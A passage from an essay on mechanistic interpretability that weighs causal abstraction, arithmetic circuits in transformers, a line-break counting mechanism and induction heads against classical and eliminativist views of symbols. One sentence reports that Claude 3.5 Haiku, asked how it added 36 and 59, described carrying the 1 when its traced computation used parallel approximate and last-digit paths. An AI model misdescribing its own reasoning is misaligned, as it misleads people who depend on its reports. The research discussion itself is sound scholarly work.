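Nothing in the definition requires φ to be a rotation. It could be any reversible function, including a complicated non-linear one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on φ, every network implements every algorithm for its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
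- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. If every input produces different activations in a layer, a sufficiently complicated function can recover the input from those activations and compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. After an intervention, the inverse function has to turn the altered variables back into activations. Since every output is produced by some state of the layer, the inverse function can map the variables to a state that produces the output the algorithm requires, so the mapping performs the computation that the network was supposed to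 perform.

Most of these assumptions are realistic. The paper shows that randomly initialised transformers almost certainly satisfy the second if their activations are exact real numbers, rather than rounded as they are on actual computers. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument, because it defeats a definition that already includes causes and unrealised possibilities.

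Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily a computer can learn such mappings. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units on the same-different task. With rotations, the match to B1 and B2 was much worse in the third layer than in the first, which would suggest that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons in an accessible form there. With non-linear functions, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed the evidence for that conclusion. The most complex functions scored over 80 per cent even on untrained networks with random weights.

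Language models gave similar results. In one task, the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable that records whether the giver was the first or second person named. Non-linear functions matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights and less accurately to small trained models that cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task.

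The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it. For one same-different algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable, no mapping scored much above 50 per cent, probably because the functions were too small. The mappings for the mango task also failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A mapping that works only for familiar names has memorised facts about them, so it is weak evidence about the model's procedure.

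### Restrictions on the mapping

A natural response is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. One reason is that later layers can easily use information available as a weighted sum, because their units compute weighted sums. In a language model with 410 million parameters, Sutter and colleagues found that linear mappings scored higher as the model learned the mango task, whereas the most complex mappings scored nearly perfectly from the start. They take this as informal support for linear mappings but say they cannot justify the preference.

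Networks sometimes encode information nonlinearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, which the networks read one at a time. In some of these networks, a vector's direction gave a symbol's identity and its magnitude gave the position, so symbols from several positions could share one line at different scales, and no rotation could separate them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, but a rule that allows only linear mappings would miss one if it existed.

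Linear mappings can also succeed when they should fail. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an absurd hypothesis about English, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A competent language model does not follow this rule, but a linear mapping can make it appear to. Suppose one unit is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and it has no effect on the rest of the network. A second unit controls the verb, which is plural if the unit is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so the second unit is −0.5 for both, and the states are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5).

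We can also use the sum and the difference of the two units as coordinates. "The man" becomes (−1.5, −0.5) and "the woman" becomes (0.5, 1.5). Copying the sum from "the woman" to "the man" gives (0.5, −0.5), which converts back to unit values of 0 and 0.5. The second unit is now above 0, so the model continues "the man" with "are". The intervention has used a difference in gender to change the verb unit, although the network itself never connects the two. The paper proves that linear mappings of this kind exist whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. It proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

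The same problem arose with a reasonable hypothesis, that a model adding two-digit numbers stores whether to carry a 1. If Llama-3.1-8B does this, replacing the stored value for 27 + 64 with the one for 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone did not find a good match, but a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates did. Removing those two coordinates from the model's activations lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, close to the result of removing two random coordinates. The model therefore seems not to rely on them to add, though networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may still store a carry elsewhere, but passing the intervention test did not show that it stored one in those two coordinates.

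Another proposal is to require that the mapping generalise to new cases. Geiger and colleagues prefer this because they think any mapping can provide control over the network but only some provide a good explanation. If a child solves the same-different task with shapes and faces by following the algorithm, she should also solve it with up and down arrows once she can tell them apart. If she failed, that would show that B2 did not represent sameness in general. Similarly, a mapping that locates B2 in a network should work on objects the researcher did not use to find the mapping.

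This requirement excludes the mapping that failed on new names. But how much it excludes depends on how different the new cases are, because the carry mapping passed its test on sums not seen in training. Someone also has to decide which cases belong to the task. If a model handles arrows but fails when they are written as words, it is unclear whether it lacks the algorithm or only fails to recognise the words as arrows.

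Philosophers have also suggested that the states in the mapping must represent something, as in Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". Geiger and colleagues discuss three conditions for this: the state carries information about the thing it represents, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can misrepresent the thing. The gender unit in the example above carries information about gender, but it fails the second condition because the network does not use that information to choose the verb. The second condition also explains why removing the supposed carry was a good test. Removal helps to show whether the network normally depends on a state, while an interchange intervention shows what would happen if we changed it.

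However, many philosophers hold that an internal state gets its content from its causal role. On that view, h3 and h4 represent whether the last two objects match because they play the role of B2 in the algorithm. We then need to know which algorithm the network implements before we can say what its states represent, so we cannot use their content as an independent standard for choosing the algorithm.

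### Several explanations of one network

Even a strict test can leave several candidate algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that a computer could check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either check succeeds.

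One study tested two candidate algorithms against a network and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. It also worked in the other direction, first searching for circuits that gave the right answers without the rest of the network. It found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. Increasing the hidden layers from two to five units raised the median number of such interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

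These counts include cases where the same algorithm appears in different places. Such cases matter less to the dispute about symbols than cases where the steps differ. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. The counts also come from tiny networks, and nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why.

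Several true descriptions of one system are not always a problem. The philosopher Shagrir examines cases in which a physical system implements several complex automata at once, which Chalmers had accepted as possible because a computer can run two programs at the same time. The two accounts of XOR differ from this case because they give rival explanations of how the same network gets the same answers. Méloux and colleagues allow that someone who only wants to predict and control a network might be content with either account. Pylyshyn could not accept both as equally good, because he considers two systems that follow different steps only weakly equivalent.

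Researchers can compare networks without naming their algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built six groups of transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four groups sort the numbers first, and two use counting to detect duplicates. The method makes variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour, then tests whether the internal vectors of two networks are as similar to each other as each is to its own variants. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting groups and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method is close to a test of strong equivalence, but it assumes that networks with the same algorithm have linearly related vectors.

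### Approximate fit

Trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm on every input. Suppose a network follows the same-different algorithm except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. Strictly speaking, it implements a different algorithm, which is the first one with that exception added. We would normally say that the network follows the simple algorithm and sometimes misrepresents the objects. But Geiger and colleagues point out that this requires us to prefer a less accurate description to a more accurate one, so we need a reason for that preference.

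There are three possible reasons to describe a network by a simple algorithm even when some of its answers don't fit. The simple algorithm may predict new behaviour better, because an exception found in one set of tests may not recur elsewhere. It is also easier to understand and use. And if the larger system treats the wrong answers as errors and corrects them, the simple algorithm describes what the system is moving towards. This last reason applies to a network that is still learning, but not to one whose weights are fixed and which receives no corrections.

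When its inputs are all 0 or 1, the hand-built network for the same-different task implements the simple algorithm exactly, but it can fail on other numbers. For the inputs 1, 0, 200, 0, the right answer is "alike" because both pairs differ. But the differences are 1 and 200, so y = 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, and the network outputs "not alike". Its exact rule is that the pairs are not alike if the larger difference is more than 199 times the smaller one. This short rule uses only the sizes of the differences, not whether objects are the same. Changing the weight from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the threshold from 199 to 1,999. The network gets closer to the simple algorithm as the weight approaches 1, but at exactly 1 it outputs "alike" for every input.

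Smolensky's limitivism describes this relation between an exact continuous rule and an approximate symbolic one. A defender of the implementational view can answer that the network was designed for inputs of 0 and 1, for which the symbolic account is exact. Both descriptions are correct, so the disagreement is about which inputs the explanation should cover.

Causal abstraction helps the implementational view, because it allows a network to implement an algorithm even when its codes overlap. But the view also needs a restriction on mappings, since without one every network implements both classical and non-classical algorithms. A successful match is also not enough to show that a network is a classical system. B1 and B2 are yes-or-no variables with no constituents, so a network that implements the same-different algorithm may still lack the structured representations that Fodor and Pylyshyn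 require.

Eliminativists can argue that if many algorithms fit a network equally well, each is only an observer's shorthand. That argument is strongest for mappings between algorithm and network that work only on the cases used to find them. It is weaker if one simple mapping predicts the effects of interventions on new inputs and the competing mappings do not, because that mapping would then capture something about the network that the others leave out.

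Griffiths and colleagues need only weak equivalence to say that arithmetic describes a model's task. Evidence against their placement of symbols would have to come from the model's intermediate steps, such as a stored carry that the model relies on even in new sums.

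## Arithmetic circuits as exact algorithms over continuous quantities

A network may add correctly without storing a carry because it does not add column by column. It could still follow a definite algorithm that works on something other than digits. Whether a network follows an algorithm is therefore a separate question from whether that algorithm manipulates symbols. Arithmetic is useful for studying the two questions separately because researchers know exactly what the task requires and have worked out several of the procedures that networks learn for it.

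### Adding angles on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Each number had its own token, so the network never received digits. The network soon memorised its training set, which was 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, the kind of delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

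The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues recovered has three steps. For modulus p:

1. Convert each number into an angle. The angle for a is w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/p, and the network stores its cosine and sine. The frequency k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle.
2. Add the two angles, here called α and β, using two trigonometric identities: cos α cos β − sin α sin β is the cosine of α + β, and sin α cos β + cos α sin β is its sine.
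3. Score each candidate answer c by cos(w_k(a + b − c)), add up the scores for several frequencies, and choose the candidate with the highest total.

For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. At frequency 1, each number is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, past the previous one, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1 degrees. The two angles add up to 411.4 degrees, a full turn plus 51.4 degrees, which is the position of 1. The network works with cosines and sines instead of angles, and the first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, the cosine of 51.4 degrees. The table shows the candidates' scores at three frequencies.

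| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but the nearest wrong answers still score 0.62. With modulus 113, they would score within 0.002 of the right answer, so a little noise could change the result. Adding frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at others.

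The trained network relied on five frequencies, and a weighted sum of their cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in its scores. Removing any one of the five made the network clearly worse. Keeping only the five lowered its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70 per cent, so the parts of the network that the algorithm leaves out were slightly harmful. This is a good reason to describe the network by the simple algorithm, even though a full list of its weights would be more accurate.

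Nanda and colleagues also found that the algorithm formed gradually, long before accuracy on new pairs jumped. Accuracy jumped as training removed the memorised answers.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Adding angles this way requires the network to multiply one number's cosine or sine by the other's. Attention can do this, because a head multiplies the vector from one position by a weight that can depend on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention gave every position the same weight and so could not multiply in this way. Both placed the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention added the angles, which the paper calls the Clock procedure. The other used a different procedure, called the Pizza.

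The Pizza procedure averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) × [cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2)]

where E_a and E_b are the points for a and b. The second factor is a direction at half the total angle, and the first is a length that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Later units double the angle. They can do so without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ordinary units can easily compute absolute values. The final score is approximately

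|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The Clock's score is the Pizza's score without the first factor. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. At frequency 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in all three cases, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. The Pizza does worst when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then at the centre and has no direction.

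Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference by removing all but one circle from the equal-attention network. The Pizza formula then explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The network got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three, since pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues also mixed ordinary and equal attention in different proportions, and found a sharp transition from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched.

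Some networks use neither procedure. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out sums met a strict test for circular codes, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks computed the sums. The task and the training data therefore do not determine the algorithm. The competing accounts here describe different networks, and experiments can tell them apart, unlike the many explanations that can fit a single network.

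### One strategy behind both

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and finding the number that fits both results.

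A prime modulus cannot be split like this, but a network can use looser sets. In the table for 3 + 5, the scores are positive for 0, 1 and 2 at frequency 1, for 1, 4 and 5 at frequency 2, and for 1, 3 and 6 at frequency 3. Only 1 is in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets. Each contains the numbers within a few steps of a central one, and the step size depends on the frequency. At frequency 2 the step is 4, because 2 × 4 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, so one step either way from 1 leads to 5 and 4.

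They tested the idea on networks with and without attention, with one to four layers and with both prime and composite moduli. Across a wide range of training settings, replacing the first-layer units with ideal single-frequency waves did not lower accuracy. They also proved that random frequencies are enough to separate right answers from wrong ones if their number is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies that networks learned also grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus. With the composite modulus 66, networks tended to learn frequencies that produce exact sets of the kind the theorem uses.

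This unifies the two procedures by leaving out the step on which they differ, how the network combines a and b. McCracken and colleagues place the shared solution at Marr's computational level, but it is more specific than a statement that the network adds. It specifies that the network intersects several sets and predicts roughly how many it needs. It is better to think of the algorithmic level as allowing coarser and finer descriptions. A Clock network and a Pizza network are strongly equivalent, in Pylyshyn's sense, under the coarse description but not under the fine one.

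It is less clear how far the strategy extends beyond addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the trigonometric algorithm to other operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a list. A later study by Dashiell Stander and colleagues found that networks trained to combine rearrangements used exact sets instead. McCracken and colleagues therefore conjecture that exact or approximate sets will appear in networks trained on any operation in this mathematical family, but they tested only addition.

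*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained on multiplication modulo a prime runs a Clock on exponents. For example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7. Since 3 is 3¹ and 4 is 3⁴ (81 leaves remainder 4), their product is 3⁵, or 243, which leaves remainder 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents, which are called discrete logarithms. Multiplication had seemed to need a messier method because the networks appeared to use every frequency at once, but they were being analysed in coordinates suited to addition. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain. A network can therefore have a compact algorithm even when an analysis of it looks messy.

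*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same method in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Given pictures of two numbers, the models learned to produce a picture of the modular sum by combining periodic features through trigonometric identities.

### Addition on a helix in language models

The networks described so far learned only arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for a similar algorithm in three general language models. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5 per cent of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. Each number was again a single token.

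In all three models, the vector for a number a is close to a fixed linear transformation of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape, which combines a line with four circles, a generalised helix. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the circle with period 10 gives the last digit.

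For 47 + 38, the period-10 circle puts 47 at 252 degrees and 38 at 288 degrees. The sum is 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the period-100 circle the angles are 169.2 and 136.8 degrees, and their sum, 306 degrees, is the position of 85. No step in this procedure computes a carry, which may be why the search for a stored carry in Llama-3.1-8B, described in the previous section, found nothing the model relied on.

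To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with a different first number, then replaced that number's vector. Inserting the real vector from the original sum raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34 on average at the best layer. Inserting the nine-quantity helix approximation raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for an approximation that keeps the nine directions along which the vectors vary most and 3.09 for a curve built from powers of the original first number, *a*.

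In GPT-J, a small group of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for a and b to the last position. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the middle layers build the helix for a + b with the same identities as the Clock, but they could not isolate that step. This helix also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. For some other tasks, including integer division and multiplying by 1.5, a helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation, so it probably doesn't capture everything these models represent about numbers.

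### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on all four basic operations. For each operation they identified a circuit by patching, then replaced every component outside the circuit with its average activation. The circuits preserved 96 per cent of the models' performance on average. In the middle and late feedforward layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough.

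Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. Given 226 − 68, one neuron becomes active because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all answers in that range. Another responds because the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons in Llama3-8B to such patterns. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. In their account, each neuron adds a little to the scores of certain answers, and the right answer gets the highest total.

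Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on matching problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. When the model got a problem wrong, the relevant neurons gave the right answer too little support, even though there were more of them on average than when it answered correctly.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons are mostly waves in a, b and a + b, with the same four periods as the helix. A neuron that fires at the peaks of a period-2 wave detects even numbers, and one that fires at the peak of a period-100 wave detects numbers in a range. Many of the heuristics are therefore what we would expect from single neurons that take a helix as input. Such neurons can still be part of an exact algorithm, as they are in the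 small modular networks. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, a neuron that supports 0, 1 and 2 only narrows down the answer, but together with neurons for the other frequencies it identifies the correct answer, 1.

Researchers still disagree about how the neurons are organised. Nikankin and colleagues treat the Fourier features, the periodic part of the number code, as only part of the mechanism, and the heuristics as separate memorised rules combined in no order. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a single procedure that runs through the layers, with the neurons carrying out its stages. The order they found in GPT-J favours their account, but nobody has isolated the step that creates the a + b helix, so a collection of memorised rules might still perform it. Accuracy on sums below 100 cannot distinguish between the two accounts, because such sums are common in the models' training text.

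### An approximate path and an exact one

Evidence from a larger commercial model suggests a mixture of the two. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace a model's feedforward layers with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. They then graph how features in this "replacement model" influence one another on a given prompt. Because the graph describes an imitation, they check it by intervening on the original model.

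In 2025, Anthropic's researchers applied the method to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it computes 36 + 59 along two paths at once. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the other path, which is exact but covers only the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. This requires no carrying, provided the estimate is off by less than 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1.

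The exact path looks more symbolic than the helix. It works like a table of sums for single digits, which the model uses in very different settings. The same feature for 6 + 9 is active when the model predicts the year of a journal volume. In one citation, the volume number was 36 and the journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year had to be 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. An operation that gives the same result for the same digits in any context resembles Marcus's operations over variables, though this one stores an answer for each pair of digits instead of a general rule.

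These findings are consistent with the helix, because a period-10 circle carries the same information as features for the last digit, and the line and the period-100 circle carry the approximate size. But the studies examined different models with different methods, so Claude 3.5 Haiku may add in another way.

### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows that features and curves can be two descriptions of the same mechanism, using another task in Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicting line breaks. Much of the text that models learn from has lines of limited width. To predict where a line will end, a model must determine how many characters the line already contains, how many it can hold and whether the next word will fit. None of this is explicit in the input, which consists only of tokens. The researchers wrapped prose at widths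 from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks reliably.

The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation. Within those dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve. Ten features, each active over its own range of counts, mark out the same curve. The curve is a compromise between giving each count its own dimension, which would require 150 dimensions, and placing the counts along a straight line, which would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

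Attention heads estimate how much room is left on a line by comparing the curve for the current character count with a similar curve for the line width. A head rotates one curve relative to the other, so that its query and key match best when the two numbers differ by a certain amount. In a simplified example with invented numbers, both quantities lie on a circle and each character takes up 2 degrees, so a width of 50 is at 100 degrees and a count of 42 is at 84. A head that rotates the count by 16 degrees aligns the two, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1. After 20 characters, the same rotation leaves them 44 degrees apart, and the cosine is 0.72. Together, several heads with different rotations give a good estimate of the remaining space.

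The model stores this estimate and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A weighted sum of the two can then determine whether the word fits.

Interventions confirm that the model uses the curve to predict line breaks. In one prompt, where the last line had reached 42 characters, replacing the part of the vector that encodes this count with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Altering only the six dimensions was enough to change the prediction. Removing them had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the count because the attention heads involved attend to them.

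Researchers have since looked for the same mechanism in models with public weights. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports features whose activations rise and fall with position in the line, similar to the ten features found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also finds that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

### Algorithms without obvious constituents

Researchers can write these procedures down in a few lines, use them to predict which problems will be hard for a network, and change the network's answer by changing an intermediate result. This is strong evidence against the expectation that networks have no compact step-by-step account, at least for tasks like these. It also weakens Stich's comparison of symbols with caloric, because in the modular networks the same point on a circle stands for 3 wherever 3 occurs as an input.

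An eliminativist can accept all this, because the eliminative view rejects symbols, not algorithms. The Clock performs rotations and then sums evidence, and neither step resembles an operation on a structured expression. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the algorithm as representing numbers as rotations and composing them. The network's representation of the sum does not contain the numbers that were added, whereas a classical expression such as "3 + 5" contains both a "3" and a "5". In the example modulo 7, the angle of 51.4 degrees came from 3 and 5, but 4 and 4 would have produced the same angle. The vector for 47 in a language model also has no separate 4, although its period-10 circle encodes the 7.

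Defenders of the implementational view can answer that the inputs and outputs are still numerals. The modular network takes two tokens from a discrete set of 113 and returns one from the same set, and each input token has its own position, as symbols in an expression do. Every computer performs some basic operations without further symbol manipulation. A processor's circuits can add two numbers in one such operation, and a program that uses it is no less symbolic. On this view, the Clock is how a transformer implements the basic operation "add", and the circles are part of that implementation.

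This answer reduces the symbolic account to the claim that the network adds, which describes the task but not the procedure. Griffiths and colleagues would agree entirely with that claim. It cannot explain why a Pizza network has lower confidence in its answer to 2 + 6 than to 4 + 4, since that depends on the positions of the points. The answer also fits poorly with Fodor and Pylyshyn's own definition of the cognitive level, which includes the Clock because the points on its circle represent numbers.

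Smolensky's view fits better, though imperfectly, since the exact account is about numerical patterns. In his circuit model, the symbolic law holds exactly only under ideal conditions, such as unlimited time. The modular network obeys the rules of arithmetic almost without exception under ordinary conditions, because selecting the highest score at the end removes small errors, but it matches the trigonometric algorithm only approximately.

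Adding two numbers is also a weak test of the classical view, because that view concerns structured thoughts. A device can add without being able to represent "(4 + 5) × 3", where the order of operations matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes that expression correctly. Its features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, as they would if the sum stood alone, but they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result for the multiplication. Which effect prevails depends on other features that represent the kind of expression. The addition may involve no symbols, but the model still has to keep track of whether 9 is the answer or an intermediate result.

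## Copying and variable-binding circuits in transformers

In an ordinary program, a variable is a named place that can hold any value, and a pointer is the stored address of a value. Transformers have neither built in, but several experiments suggest that they can learn both during training. If these are variables and pointers in the classical sense, the network should treat every value alike, and changing a pointer should make the network retrieve whatever is at the new address.

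### Copying what came next

The simplest of these mechanisms is the pair of attention heads, mentioned earlier, that continues a repeated sequence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. It needs another head in an earlier layer to do this. Barez and colleagues use the string ABCAB, which should continue with C.

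| Position | Token | Added by the earlier head | Matches the query at position 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | no |
| 2 | B | "comes after A" | no |
| 3 | C | "comes after B" | yes |
| 4 | A | "comes after C" | no |
| 5 | B | "comes after A" | no |

The earlier head copies the identity of each token into the running vector of the next position. At position 5 the current token is B, so the induction head's query matches the key at position 3, which encodes "comes after B". The head then copies the token there, C, and the model predicts it.

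The same weights would continue XYZXY with Z. The symbolic version of the rule is to find, for any token x, a position that comes after an x and output the token there. This resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's operation that produces P from any expression of the form P&Q. If the symbolic reading is right, the rule should work even for tokens that never occur together in ordinary text. Random tokens test this directly, because a table of memorised word pairs would fail on them.

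Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced this improvement, but for large models the evidence was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from three larger language models. On synthetic sequences, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight small open models it examined. However, removing the feedforward layer at the same depth harmed copying at least as much as removing the strongest head, so copying does not depend on attention alone.

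The rule is also less strict than it looks. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that a two-layer induction circuit can match contexts by degrees. In a simple version, each earlier position gets the weight

e^(βm)

where m is the number of recent tokens that match and β depends on the size of the attention weights. Suppose the last two tokens are "A B". Earlier in the text, "A B" occurred once, followed by C, and "D B" occurred three times, each time followed by E. If we ignore positions where neither token matches, a β of 1 gives C a weight of e² = 7.4 and E a weight of 3e = 8.2, so E is slightly more likely. With a β of 5, C gets 98 per cent of the probability. The circuit follows the exact rule only in the limit of large β.

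This is close to what Smolensky's limitivism predicts, and the departures from the rule are useful here because exact matches of long contexts are rare. A model that counted only exact matches would give no probability to any continuation it had not yet seen. The small transformers that D'Angelo and colleagues trained matched or outperformed standard counting methods where partial matches carried information. A classicist can reply that symbolic programs have long used partial matches to predict words, so the result counts against the exact copying rule but not against every symbolic account of the circuit.

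Some copying also depends on meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words or concepts and handle tasks such as translating single words. These heads work alongside the ordinary induction heads, which are vital for copying nonsense. When the researchers removed the ordinary heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

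### Following a chain of assignments

An induction head takes a single step, but finding a variable's value in a program often requires following one variable to another. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 short programs. Each has 16 lines of assignments, followed by a line specifying the variable whose value the model must give. For example, if a program contains the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, finding the value of z takes three steps: from z to q, from q to b, and from b to 8. Other lines form irrelevant chains, some of which branch off from the relevant one.

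The network learned in three phases. At first it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12 per cent of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because it began answering with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often works because long chains tend to start early in the program. Much later, accuracy jumped again and eventually exceeded 99.9 per cent on new programs.

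If the final network follows the chain, the value should pass from one link to the next. To test this, Wu and colleagues ran each program again with a different digit at the start of the chain and copied internal states from that run into the original one. In the example, the states that changed the answer were first at the 8, then at the b in "q = b", then at the q in "z = q", and finally at the query. The value moved along the chain in successive layers, mostly between layers 6 and 9. One attention head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps, much as a program can reuse a subroutine.

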